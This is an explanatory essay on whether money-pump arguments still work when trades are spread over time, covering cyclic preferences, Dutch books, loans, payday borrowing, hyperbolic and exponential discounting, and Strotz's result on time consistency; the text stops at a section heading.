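# Money pumps over time: whether slow exchanges count, and why some theorists require rapid trades

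## What is a money pump, and where does time enter it?

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person with less than if she had never traded, even though each trade is acceptable by the preferences she has when she makes it. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test whether a set of preferences is rational. In the usual examples, the person has cyclic preferences, which means that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, all at the same time. If she starts with A, a trader can swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A, charging a small fee along the way. She ends up with A again, minus the fee.

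The trades in these examples follow one another within minutes, but many real exchanges take months or years. A borrower takes out a loan one year and repays it in another, and a buyer pays in spring for something that arrives in autumn. A money pump with a long gap between trades is called a delayed pump, and theorists disagree about whether such a loss counts against the rationality of the person who suffers it.

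### The professor and the three contracts

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave the first printed example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring it. A department head offers Mr. S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank outweighs a difference of $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because a difference of $1,000 outweighs rank. A sensible person might make each of these comparisons on its own.

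Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a dean who takes bribes. The professor starts with contract A. He prefers C to A, so he pays the dean $20 to swap A for C. He prefers B to C, so he pays another $20 for B. He prefers A to B, so he pays a third $20 to get A back. He is now $60 poorer, and because his preferences have not changed, the dean can repeat the trades.

A money pump needs only one fee. In the version that Gustafsson analyses, the person makes two free swaps, from A to C and from C to B, and then pays to swap B for A. This leaves her with A⁻, which is A with a little less money. For this to work, she has to prefer A to A⁻ and A⁻ to B. Gustafsson assumes that some such A⁻ exists on the grounds that anyone who strictly prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so a small enough fee would not remove the preference. Without this assumption, a person could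 escape the pump by being unwilling to pay for anything, however much she preferred it. The name "money pump" came later than the example, and Gustafsson traces it to work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips in 1965.

Cyclic preferences can arise easily. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who has a sweet tooth but takes the smaller amount of sugar whenever she can't taste a difference. She can't tell one lump from two, or two from three, but she can tell one from three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Rabinowicz's example in *Money Pump with Foresight* is a lawn that people can cross to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so passers-by see each further crossing as an improvement, yet they prefer the untouched lawn to the lawn after a great many crossings.

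### The loss as a symptom

Davidson and colleagues mainly argued that a rational choice picks an option to which the person prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, since whichever of the three jobs he takes, he prefers one of the others. They describe the paid trades after making this argument, and Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept for free. They may only have wanted to illustrate that he would regret any choice.

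Later writers focus on the loss. Rabinowicz separates their claim that a trader can exploit a person with cyclic preferences from their further claim that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. He accepts the first claim but doubts the second, because preferences can have good grounds and still be costly to act on.

On either view the argument is not a forecast about anyone's bank balance. Most people with cyclic preferences will never meet a dean like Gustafsson's. He asks only for some possible situation in which an otherwise rational person ends up paying for what she could have kept for free, although she knew in advance the whole series of offers. That last condition excludes cases where the trader simply knows more than she does, since losing to a better-informed trader is no sign of a fault in one's preferences. (Whether a person who foresees the later offers would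 still accept the first one is a separate and much argued question.)

In a money pump, the agent gives up something she herself wants and gets nothing she wants in return. The loss can be as small as a penny, and it need not be money. Gustafsson points out that someone who does not care about having more money does nothing irrational by losing some. The trader's offers expose a fault that the agent's preferences already had.

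### Dutch books

The theory of belief has a similar device, the Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument built on it goes back to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and its usual conclusion is that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. A supplement in the same encyclopedia gives an example in which someone believes a statement and its negation each to degree 0.51. She will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Together the bets cost her $1.02 and return exactly $1.

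A Dutch book tests beliefs, whereas a money pump tests preferences. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) groups the two arguments together as attempts to judge attitudes by the results of acting on them, and rejects both. Many defenders of the Dutch book would reply that their argument is not about the loss itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a popular reading on which the book is only a "dramatic device" for displaying a kind of inconsistency. There is a good reason for this reading, since a person with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, and a friendly bookie could reverse the bets and guarantee her a gain. The trouble with her beliefs therefore cannot be that they will in fact cost her money.

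The two arguments also differ in how they involve time. The woman who spends $1.02 can buy both bets at the same time. The trades in a money pump have to happen in order, because each one starts from what the last one left the person holding. If the dean offered the whole circle of trades as a single deal, the professor would refuse to hand over contract A and $60 in exchange for contract A. Rabinowicz similarly points out that when a bookie offers several bets all at once, a person who finds each of them fair can still add them up and refuse the whole set.

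Some Dutch books do require bets made at different times. Philosophers call these diachronic and use them to defend rules for how beliefs should change as evidence comes in. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) gives an example in which a person makes three wagers, the third of which she cannot make at the same time as the other two. In one outcome, she gains 8 cents on the first wager and 50 cents on the second, then loses 60 cents on the third, for a net loss of 2 cents. She loses the same amount in every other outcome. This is the closest thing in the theory of belief to a delayed pump. The bookie has his plan from the start, but he needs her to hold one set of opinions when she makes the first two wagers and another when she makes the third.

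### What a later payment is worth now

When the goods in a trade arrive on different dates, someone's preference between them can depend on the timing. Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 in a year. The discount factor measures the strength of this preference. It is the present worth of one unit that arrives one period later. With a yearly factor of 0.8, $1 next year is worth 80 cents now, and $125 next year is worth $100 now, which is called its present value.

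The same fact can be expressed as a discount rate, which is the extra that a person requires for waiting. Here it is 25% a year, because she will wait a year for $100 only if it grows to $125. A rate r corresponds to a factor of 1/(1 + r), so a factor of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of 25%, not 20% (1/1.25 = 0.8). If she applies the same factor to every further year, a payment two years away keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its value, and $125 in two years has a present value of $80. But she might instead discount the first year steeply and later years hardly at all.

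The same factor of 0.8 can have different sources. Suppose her bank pays 25% interest. Then $100 now will be $125 next year, and anyone who gets her to wait a year for her $100 has cost her $25, however patient she is. Or suppose there is a one-in-five chance that whoever owes her the money will vanish before paying. Then a promise of $125 is worth $100 on average, even if she is perfectly patient. She has a pure time preference if, apart from lost interest and risk, she cares less about a benefit merely because it comes later.

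Pain is a better test of pure time preference than money, because people can lend and borrow money. Suppose a dentist can spare a patient either an hour of toothache this week or sixty-five minutes of the same toothache next year, and the patient is certain to be alive at both times. If she chooses the shorter relief this week only because it comes sooner, she has a pure time preference.

Whether a person loses anything by discounting future money depends partly on why she discounts it. If she takes $100 now instead of $110 next year and banks it at 25% interest, she has $125 after a year, and the trader who made the exchange with her has not exploited her. If she makes the same choice from impatience and spends the $100 at once, she receives $10 less than if she had waited, though she might fairly reply that she got the money sooner, as she wanted.

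### Three times that are easy to confuse

A trade involves three times: when the person agrees to it, when its goods arrive, and the moment from which she evaluates them, which is the "now" in her present values. In the dean's office these hardly need separating, because the offers come minutes apart, the contracts cover the same period of work, and the professor judges all of them from the same afternoon.

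The pace of the trades, the date the goods arrive, and the time at which a person evaluates them can vary separately. A dealer and a client can complete ten exchanges in a minute over payments due in 2050. A professor can swap contracts once a year for a job that begins only after the last swap. A person can also make no trades for a year and then rank an approaching payment differently against the alternatives, though only the time from which she evaluates it has changed.

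Davidson and colleagues considered the objection that someone might reasonably prefer x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x at another. They replied that x at the first time and x at the second are different alternatives, so the preferences form a ranking with no cycle: x₁ above y, y above z, and z above x₂. But if a change of date always makes a new alternative, then no series of trades that takes any time ever returns to its starting point, and nobody has cyclic preferences that a trader could expose.

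Gustafsson raises the general difficulty that, with no limit on how finely outcomes may be divided, every alleged violation disappears under some finer description. His own rule is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. The rule is sensible, but it does not settle whether a difference in dates makes outcomes different, because people who disagree about pure time preference disagree about whether a rational person may care that a good comes on Tuesday rather than Monday.

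The 1955 paper also raises a harder worry. Choices "necessarily occur at different times", so each of Mr. S.'s choices might reflect a momentary ranking that is rational in itself. Davidson and colleagues thought it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts for a period, and particular choices as evidence of it. On that view, the three choices are evidence that Mr. S.'s preferences are irrational, though Davidson and colleagues would reconsider if they learned that he had changed his mind about A and C after the first two. Gustafsson likewise stipulates that preferences stay constant throughout his decision problems. That assumption is easy to grant if the offers are five minutes apart, but it is a substantial claim about the person if they are a year apart.

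The difference between the three times begins to matter when the dean trades more slowly. Suppose he makes one offer each spring for three years, and the contracts are for a job that begins after the last offer. The professor pays $20 three times and ends with the contract he had. At a discount factor of 0.8, his fees have a present value at the first trade of 20 + 16 + 12.80 = $48.80 rather than $60, but he has still received nothing in return. It is hard to see why the slower pace should excuse him, provided that he held all three preferences throughout. If he came to prefer A to B only in the third spring, he may never have had cyclic preferences, and may simply have changed his mind and paid to act on it.

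Now suppose that each job begins as soon as he trades for it, and that the salaries are annual. After the first trade he works for a year as an assistant professor at $6,000, and after the second he works for a year as an associate professor at $5,500. He then trades back to the full professorship. He would have earned $5,000 in each of those years if he had never traded, so he has gained $1,500 in salary and paid $60 in fees, but he has also spent two years at a lower rank. By his own ranking, the first year was better than the one he gave up (he prefers C to A) and the second was worse (he prefers A to B). It is no longer clear that he has less than he would have had by staying put, so it is no longer clear that this is a money pump.

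Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, distinguishes strong from weak money pumps. He wrote about lotteries, but the distinction also helps with the job example. A strong money pump returns both parties to exactly the situation they began in, with nothing coming due in the meantime, so the trader can run it again immediately. A weak money pump returns the person only to the situation she would have reached without trading, after some of the lotteries have paid out, and the trader cannot repeat it on the spot. Neither definition specifies a length of time. The contracts for a future job come close to a strong pump however slowly the dean works. The jobs that begin at once are not even a weak pump, because the professor has lived through two years that he would otherwise have spent differently.

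One commenter on Armstrong's post did not see slowness as a problem. In response to the idea that a victim would catch on after a round or two, the commenter imagined a group of traders who take her money "over the course of years". Every pump takes some time, including the one in the dean's office. Anyone who thinks that five minutes of such trading shows a fault in her preferences, but that five years of it does not, must either say how long a delay is too long or identify a relevant difference other than duration.

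## Is a loan at a high interest rate a money pump?

Suppose a borrower has a yearly discount factor of 0.8, and a lender offers her $100 now in return for $120 in a year. The repayment's present value to her is 0.8 × $120 = $96, so she gains $4 by accepting.

A year later the lender offers to roll the loan over. She can pay only the $20 of interest and keep the $100 for another year on the same terms. Clearing the debt would cost her $120 now. Rolling it over would cost her $20 now and $120 next year, which has a present value of $20 + $96 = $116. She gains another $4 by rolling it over, so she does. If she does this every year and repays the $100 at the end of the tenth year, she pays $20 ten times and $100 once, a total of $300 for a loan of $100.

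At the start, those payments are worth much less than $300 to her. The ten interest payments have a present value of 20 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰) = $71.41, and the final $100 has a present value of 100 × 0.8¹⁰ = $10.74. The total is about $82, so she gains almost $18. Even if she paid $20 a year for ever, the payments would be worth only $80 to her, because 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4.

Most people would call this trade, even though it looks a lot like a money pump. The borrower accepts every step, her balance only falls once the first day is over, and she ends up $200 poorer than if she had never met the lender. But the dean gave the professor back the contract he started with, whereas the borrower has not returned to her starting point, because she had an extra $100 to spend in the first year. She also endorses the plan at every date. In the fifth year she would be delighted if the lender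 forgave the debt, as would anyone who still owes money for goods they have received. But if she has to choose between repaying and rolling over, she prefers to roll over, as she planned.

Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, describes how economists came to the usual view that a high discount rate is a person's own business and only inconsistent sets of preferences are open to criticism. He notes that this standard is easy to meet. Someone who discounts at a constant rate never departs from her plans, even if those plans will ruin her.

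No series of loans can pump a person who applies one constant factor to money. Suppose a trader found such a series, so that the trades together left her with less money on some date and with more on none. Their total present value at the start would then be negative. But each trade was worth at least zero to her when she accepted it. Because her factor is constant, looking at a trade from a year earlier multiplies its whole value by 0.8, which cannot turn a gain into a loss. So each trade was worth at least zero from the start as well, and the total cannot be negative. (With other discount functions, a trade can look good in the fifth year and bad from the first, and the proof fails.)

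### What it means to end up with less

Whether a loan leaves someone with less depends on what we compare. If we compare only final balances, the borrower ends up $200 worse off. If we compare the whole streams of payments, she receives $100 at the start, then pays $20 in each of the next nine years and $120 in the tenth. Borrowing leaves her better off on the first date and worse off on the later ones, so it is not dominated by staying out of debt.

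Comparing final balances is right if the borrower has no use for the money in the meantime. If she leaves the $100 in a drawer for ten years and pays the interest out of her salary, she has paid $200 and gained nothing. But if her factor of 0.8 reflects a safe investment that pays 25% a year, she can invest the $100, pay the interest out of the proceeds, repay the loan and finish about $166 richer. The lender receives the same payments in both cases, so those payments alone are not enough to determine whether he has exploited her.

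Counting the timing of money as a benefit may seem too easy a defence. In the forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, one participant complained that any pump stops being a pump if we say that the victim enjoys being pumped. Another replied that whether a trade has a hidden benefit doesn't depend on the trades around it, and that a rational person who wanted the benefit would look for a cheaper way to get it. We can test the borrower this way. If she pays 20% because she wants her money early, she should switch to a lender who charges 15%. If she doesn't switch, wanting money early can't fully explain why she pays 20%.

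People may also change their view of a deal as it goes on. In the comments on *Money pumping*, Armstrong considers someone who pays to be rid of an uncertainty that makes her nervous. He suggests that most people feel at the time that they are buying a service, but later feel that they were pumped. Borrowers may well feel the same once they have only payments left. That regret is weak evidence of a pump, because the borrower in the example foresaw those payments and accepted them.

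### Gains from trade

Suppose the lender has a discount factor of 0.95. He gives up $100 and receives $120 a year later, which is worth $114 to him now. He gains $14 and she gains $4, and neither has made a mistake. He would accept any interest rate above about 5.3%, and she would accept any rate below 25%. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Banks, money, and the credit market*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes credit as benefiting both sides, though their interests conflict over the rate. Over the full ten years, the present value of the gains to each of them is about $112 for the lender and $18 for the borrower. One could call that a hard or even unfair bargain, but she can accept it without having irrational preferences.

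The constant factor of 0.8 also makes her look more reckless than an actual borrower would be. As she borrows, she has more money now and less later, so an extra dollar today becomes less valuable to her relative to a later one. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* gives the standard result that a borrower does best when her discount rate equals the interest rate. Someone whose discount rate starts at 25% will therefore stop borrowing at 20% interest once she has brought enough of her spending forward to lower her discount rate to 20%.

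Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study efficient arrangements among consumers with different discount factors. They show that, under a common assumption about how attitudes to risk change with wealth, the group can behave like a single person whose discount rate falls over time, even if each member discounts at a constant rate. So a pattern that would count as a flaw in one person's discounting can come from efficient dealings among people without that flaw.

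### Payday loans renewed every month

A participant in the same forum discussion raised the harder case of some people with a regular salary who take out a very expensive loan before each payday for years. The participant argued that these borrowers gain nothing lasting, because they only move their salary forward by two weeks, and that they could escape by scrimping for a few months. So we can't even conclude from their steady routine that they have a high discount rate.

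Suppose a worker borrows $100 two weeks before each monthly payday and repays $110 when her salary arrives. Her neighbour earns the same but puts $100 aside each payday for the second half of the month. Both have $100 to spend in mid-month, but from the second payday onwards the neighbour has $10 more every month. The worker's only advantage comes on the first payday, when she spends the $100 that her neighbour puts aside. Her fees cancel out that $100 after ten months and total $1,200 after ten years.

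Another participant replied that a high discount rate does explain the habit, because an endless series of fees can have a finite present value that is smaller than the value of getting money early. The arithmetic is right, since anyone who discounts by more than 10% a month will prefer $100 now to $10 a month forever. The borrower did get an advance, if only on the first payday, so the loans are not a money pump for someone who really is that impatient.

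But a rate of 10% a month compounds to about 214% a year. Someone who discounts money that steeply would turn down a safe investment that tripled her money in a year. The borrower with a yearly factor of 0.8 discounts far less steeply, since $10 a month forever is worth about $533 to her now. The participant who defended the habit as consistent also doubted that many of these borrowers discount so steeply, and suspected that they rank expenses by urgency instead of importance. A third participant thought that for any payday loan, some time preference would make it rational, but that not every borrower has the time preference her loans would require.

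The blog post *Avoiding hyperbolic discounting* argues that people who would take $50 now over $100 in a month need not be applying a high constant discount rate. If they halved the value of money for every month of delay, they would also sell a promise of $4,096 in a year for $1 today. A person's other choices can therefore show whether impatience explains her borrowing. It does not if she happily waits a year for a 10% return elsewhere.

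The borrower may instead be wrong about how patient she will be. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose discount factor varies at random and who may overestimate the chance that they will be more patient later. Their preferences are time-consistent, meaning that they rank future options the same way at every moment unless they get new information. A payday borrower like this might take each loan expecting to find it easier to save next month, then be just as impatient when next month comes. She loses money because her forecast was wrong, and better information about herself would help her even if her preferences stayed the same.

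Poverty can also make the routine very hard to break. The neighbour went without $100 once, but for someone with nothing to spare, that may mean missing the rent. According to Callender, the economist Irving Fisher thought that poverty exaggerates the needs of the present and so makes impatience "partly rational". The worker may have no cheaper way of getting through the month, even though she can see that a cheaper way would leave her better off in a year.

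### Saving at a low rate while borrowing at a high one

Impatience can't explain every expensive debt. Suppose someone keeps $1,000 in a savings account at 2% and owes $1,000 on a credit card at 20%. Over a year she earns $20 and pays $200. In money alone, keeping both accounts is dominated by using the savings to clear the card, which would let her spend exactly as much today and have $180 more next year. No constant discount rate justifies her choice, because borrowing at 20% makes sense only if she discounts the future by at least 20% a year, and saving at 2% makes sense only if she discounts it by at most 2%.

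This comes closer to a money pump than the ten-year loan does. Its slowness is incidental, because she could open both accounts on the same afternoon and only the loss takes a year. The participant in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* who raised the case suggested that people feel the safety of savings more strongly than the risk of debt, which would leave them content with each account separately.

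That participant's main example was the Australian pension system, which at the time of the discussion required workers to pay 9% of their salary into a retirement account. Most workers also took out large loans, often from the same few institutions, at a higher interest rate than their accounts earned. Others replied that a compulsory payment, like a mugging, is not a money pump, because a pump has to work through the victim's own preferences. These workers may have preferred to use the 9% to pay off their loans.

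A second reply was that savings provide liquidity, which is money a person can use immediately. If the card holder clears her debt and then loses her job, the card company may cut her credit limit just when she needs it, and her landlord may not accept cards at all. On this view she pays $180 a year for a kind of insurance, so she gets something for her money. The test is again whether she could get the same protection for less. If $300 would cover any emergency she is worried about, she could use the other $700 to reduce the debt and save $126 a year. If she refuses to do this, liquidity explains only part of her loss.

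### A repayment after death

The proof that a constant discounter cannot be pumped assumes that money is useful to her on every date involved. *Mortality and Discounting*, a post on the same forum, uses this assumption to construct a puzzle. Suppose someone has a yearly discount factor of 0.8 and is certain to die within 100 years. To her, $1 now is worth as much as 1.25¹⁰⁰ dollars, or about $4.9 billion, in 100 years. A trader offers to pay her a dollar more than that in 100 years if she lends him $1 today. By her discount factor, she should accept, but she will be dead when the repayment is due.

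The mistake is to apply the factor to the money instead of to the good it does her. In the standard model that Callender sets out, a person first asks how much an outcome would be worth to her at the time it happens, and then discounts that value for the delay. If she does not care what happens to her estate, $4.9 billion after her death is worth nothing to her, and 0.8¹⁰⁰ times nothing is still nothing. She should keep her dollar. If she cares about her heirs, the payment may be worth a great deal, and the trader has offered her an excellent investment. (He also has to find $4.9 billion. If he never means to pay, the scheme is ordinary fraud.)

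The writer expects the reply that a person's chance of being alive should enter the calculation, and objects that the discount factor was already supposed to cover uncertainty about payment. Some people use the discount factor that way, but they don't have to. Callender describes a formula by the nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons that has separate terms for the usefulness of a good, the probability of getting it and the discount for time. With separate terms, a person can be certain that a payment will arrive and that it will do her no good.

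The writer also concludes that any method of discounting must either ignore death or allow preference reversals, which are changes in how a person ranks two dated options caused only by the passage of time. The argument is that a discount function ought to reach zero at some point because we die, and no exponential function does. But the conclusion does not follow if the cut-off is a fixed date. Suppose someone knows that she will die in 2090. She discounts benefits before 2090 by a factor of 0.8 a year and gives no weight to anything later. Her rankings do not change as the years pass, because the cut-off and the relative weights of any two earlier dates stay the same. They would change if the cut-off moved with her. If she always ignored everything more than sixty years ahead, a benefit in 2100 would count for nothing until 2040 and then begin to matter.

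The same holds if she does not know when she will die. Each year she survives raises her chances of reaching every later date by the same proportion, so it does not change how she ranks those dates. The puzzle does show that a constant discount factor for money is at best an approximation, and a very bad one over periods longer than a lifetime.

### Is impatience itself irrational?

Even if no trader can pump the ten-year borrower, some philosophers would call her irrational if her factor of 0.8 comes from a pure time preference. With that factor, an hour of pain today counts as much as about nine hours of pain ten years from now.

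Callender traces the objection through several writers. Henry Sidgwick held that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. Frank Ramsey attributed discounting to a "weakness of imagination", and John Rawls denied that it is rational to care more or less about something merely because of when it happens. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, observes that many people who reject the view that we should always do what is best for ourselves still accept its claim about time. They agree, for example, that we should not postpone a pain when we know that this will make it much worse.

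The objection to the borrower does not depend on a money pump. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, distinguishes demands that a person's attitudes fit together from demands that she have good reasons for them. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples violates the first kind of demand. Someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason may lack a justification, but her preferences do not conflict. The borrower's choices also fit together, and the objection is that the mere date of a benefit gives her no reason to care less about it. Conversely, a person who is neutral about time can still have the professor's cyclic preferences and lose money to the dean.

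There are several replies to this charge. A follower of David Hume can say that basic preferences need no reasons. Others, including Lowry and Peterson, whom Podgorski discusses, hold that a difference in time can be neutral, neither supporting a preference nor counting against it. A third reply is that the borrower's wish to have things early gives her a reason to do so, just as a liking for chocolate gives someone a reason to choose it. Podgorski points out that these replies would equally excuse a man who chooses an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday over one with anaesthetic on Monday, simply because he hates pain on Mondays. He leaves readers to decide whether this refutes the replies or shows that the demand for reasons was weaker than it looked.

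Saying that the impatient person acts against her own interests does not help much either. As Podgorski argues, rationality does not seem to require people to care only about their own welfare, since they may also care about others or about making beautiful things. If it requires only that they give their welfare some weight, an impatient person can do that and still want her pleasures early. To rule out that preference, the critic has to return to the claim that it is arbitrary.

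Some of the best-known attacks on discounting are about society rather than one person's life. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) recall that Ramsey called discounting future enjoyments ethically indefensible. They contrast his view with the economist Tjalling Koopmans's argument that no satisfactory ranking of a wide enough range of infinitely long futures treats every generation equally. Kenneth Arrow accepted that argument with some reluctance. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, instead defends discounting on the grounds that people may be partial to the generations closest to them. Neither argument does much to justify the borrower's discounting, because she has a finite life and is discounting her own welfare.

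One defence that does apply to her is based on personal identity. As people age, they lose memories and change their values, so she may be less closely connected to herself in ten years than to herself next week. Perhaps it is therefore reasonable for her to care less about her more distant self. Podgorski tests this idea with a man who needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will suspend his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If weaker connections justified less concern, he would have some reason to choose the two-hour operation, but Podgorski thinks he should clearly choose the one-hour operation.

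Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this the best justification for discounting but objects to it on other grounds. He argues that its standard version, which treats both connectedness and continuity over time as reasons for concern, can justify only a form of discounting that leaves a person open to exploitation.

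## Which discount rates make preferences reverse as time passes?

The borrower with a constant factor of 0.8 keeps to her plans, so no series of loans can pump her. Other people change their minds as the payment dates approach. Lattimore and Hutter give a familiar example in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, though they have learned nothing new about either payment. A trader can sometimes profit from such a reversal, so it matters which discount functions produce one.

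Suppose a woman can keep either ticket S, which pays $60 in year 4, or ticket L, which pays $100 in year 5. For simplicity, a dollar does her as much good in one year as in another, so she can apply her discount function directly to the money. She weights each payment by 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in years. In year 0, L is worth 100/6 = $16.67 to her and S is worth 60/5 = $12, so she prefers L. In year 4, S pays immediately and is worth the full $60, while L is still a year away and is worth 100/2 = $50, so she now prefers S.

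| Year in which she compares the tickets | Value of S | Value of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00 | $16.67 |
| 1 | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $20.00 | $25.00 |
| 3 | $30.00 | $33.33 |
| 3.5 | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| 4 | $60.00 | $50.00 |

Both tickets become more valuable to her as they approach, but S gains value faster towards the end because it is closer. Her preference switches at year 3.5, when each ticket is worth $40 to her.

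Her preference would reverse only if S paid between $50 and $83.33. If S paid less, she would prefer L throughout, and if S paid more, she would prefer S throughout.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

An exponential discounter gives a benefit d years away a weight of δ^d, where δ is her discount factor. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a constant rate for the sake of simplicity. It also rules out reversals. In year τ, the value of L divided by the value of S is

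100δ^(5−τ) / 60δ^(4−τ) = (100/60) × δ.

The year τ has cancelled out, so she prefers L at every date if δ is above 0.6 and S at every date if it is below 0.6. If δ is 0.8, L is worth $32.77 and S $24.58 in year 0, and L is worth $80 and S $60 in year 4, so L is worth a third more both times. If δ is 0.5, she prefers S in year 0 ($3.75 against $3.13) and still prefers it in year 4 ($60 against $50). She is then less patient in year 0 than the woman whose weights are 1/(1 + delay), but her preference never reverses.

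A hyperbolic discounter weights a payoff d years away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. To wait d + 1 years instead of d, she requires a payoff larger by the fraction k/(1 + kd). With k = 1, this is 100% for the first year of delay, 50% for the second and 20% for the fifth. In year 0, the gap between the two tickets is her fifth year of delay, so she will choose L if it pays at least 20% more than S. By year 4, the same gap is her first year of delay, so L would have to pay 100% more. L pays about 67% more, so she prefers L in year 0 but S in year 4.

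Economists often use a simpler function called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. An immediate benefit has a weight of 1, and a benefit d years away has a weight of βδ^d. The factor β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of every later benefit, and δ works as in exponential discounting. Suppose β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. From year 0 to year 3, both tickets lie in the future, so β reduces them equally and L is worth one and a half times as much as S. In year 4, S is immediate, so β no longer applies to it. S is now worth $60, while L is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × $100 = $54. This sudden switch happens for these two tickets whenever δ is above 0.6 and βδ is below 0.6.

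### Strotz's result

Among discount functions that depend only on delay, the exponential ones are the only ones that never produce a reversal. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved this for a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over a period and can reconsider her plan at any moment. His proof uses calculus, but a version in whole years needs only division:

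1. Let w(d) be the weight of a benefit d years away, with w(0) = 1.
2. Compare a benefit in year 4 with one in year 5. In year 0, a unit in year 5 counts for w(5)/w(4) as much as a unit in year 4. In year 1 the ratio is w(4)/w(3), and by year 4 it is w(1)/w(0).
3. A time-consistent person must have the same ratio in each of these years. If two of the ratios differed, we could pick a pair of payments whose own ratio lay between them, and she would rank those payments one way in one year and the other way in another.
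4. The same argument applies to any later pair of neighbouring years, so w(d + 1)/w(d) is the same at every delay. Call it δ.
5. Since w(0) = 1 and each further year multiplies the weight by δ, w(d) = δ^d.

With weights of 1/(1 + delay), year 5's weight divided by year 4's is 0.83 in year 0 but 0.5 in year 4. The ratio of the tickets' payoffs, $60 in year 4 to $100 in year 5, is 0.6. Because 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 0.83, the person prefers the $100 ticket in year 0 and the $60 ticket in year 4.

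Strotz illustrates the result with someone who decides in 1956 how to divide her consumption between 1957 and 1958. When 1957 arrives, she will confirm her decision only if the relative weight she gives the two years has not changed. He calls this the "harmony case." He thinks most people are born giving too much weight to the near future and learn to plan consistently from their parents and social pressure.

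Some reversals favour the later benefit. Lattimore and Hutter describe someone who cares only about the current period and the next one, and who can take a prize once. It is worth 1/2 if she takes it now, 2/3 if she waits one period, 3/4 if she waits two, and so on. She plans to wait one period for the larger prize, but by then a still larger prize is one period away, so she waits again and never collects anything. An exponential discounter might also wait for a while, but not forever. With a discount factor of 0.8, she would wait one period, because the discounted value of doing so is 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53, compared with 0.50 for taking the prize immediately and 0.64 × 3/4 = 0.48 for waiting two periods.

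The person who never collects the prize loses all of it without meeting a trader. Her case is extreme because the last date she cares about moves later every period. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that if a person's weights change very little as time passes, she loses little by changing her plans, as measured by her original weights. An exponential discounter who makes small rounding errors therefore loses little.

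### Weights attached to dates

Strotz's result applies only to weights that depend on delay. He gives the example of looking forward to champagne on 26 September. The weight he gives it depends on delay if he cares about it more as the date comes closer, but not if he gives that day a special weight because it is his birthday.

Another woman might have the same weights in year 0 as the hyperbolic discounter: 1 for year 0, 1/2 for year 1, 1/3 for year 2, and so on to 1/6 for year 5. In year 0, the two women would answer every question about future payments the same way. But this woman attaches the weights to calendar years, so she does not restart the list when year 4 arrives. Year 5 still counts for five-sixths as much as year 4, so L is then worth $83.33 to her, against $60 for S. Her discount rate falls from 100% for the first year to 20% for the fifth, yet her preference never reverses.

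Lattimore and Hutter give the general condition. Let w_s(t) be the weight that a person in year s gives to a benefit in year t. She is time-consistent if and only if, for every s, there is a positive number a_s such that

w_s(t) = a_s × w_0(t) for every year t from s onwards.

Her later weights must be her original weights all multiplied by the same number. For the woman who attaches her weights to years, that number is 5 in year 4, since 1/5 becomes 1 and 1/6 becomes 5/6.

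Multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged, which proves one half of the result. The other half starts with two payments in different future years that she values equally in year 0. If she is time-consistent, she must still value them equally in year s, so the relative weight of those two years cannot have changed. The same holds for every pair of years, so all the weights must have changed by the same factor. If weights also depend only on delay, as Strotz assumed, discounting must again be exponential.

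The condition also covers people who become more patient with age. Suppose a woman of twenty discounts each year before she is forty by a factor of 0.5 and each later year by a factor of 0.9. If she keeps to this schedule, she is time-consistent, even though her discount rate is not constant. Suppose instead that at twenty she applies 0.5 to every future year, and at forty she applies 0.9 to every future year. She is an exponential discounter at both ages, but her preferences still reverse. If S pays her $60 at forty and L pays her $100 at forty-one, she prefers S when she is twenty and L when she is forty. So an exponential discounter avoids reversals only if she keeps the same factor or changes it on a schedule that her earlier weights already included.

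### "If your discount rate is not constant, you are a money pump"

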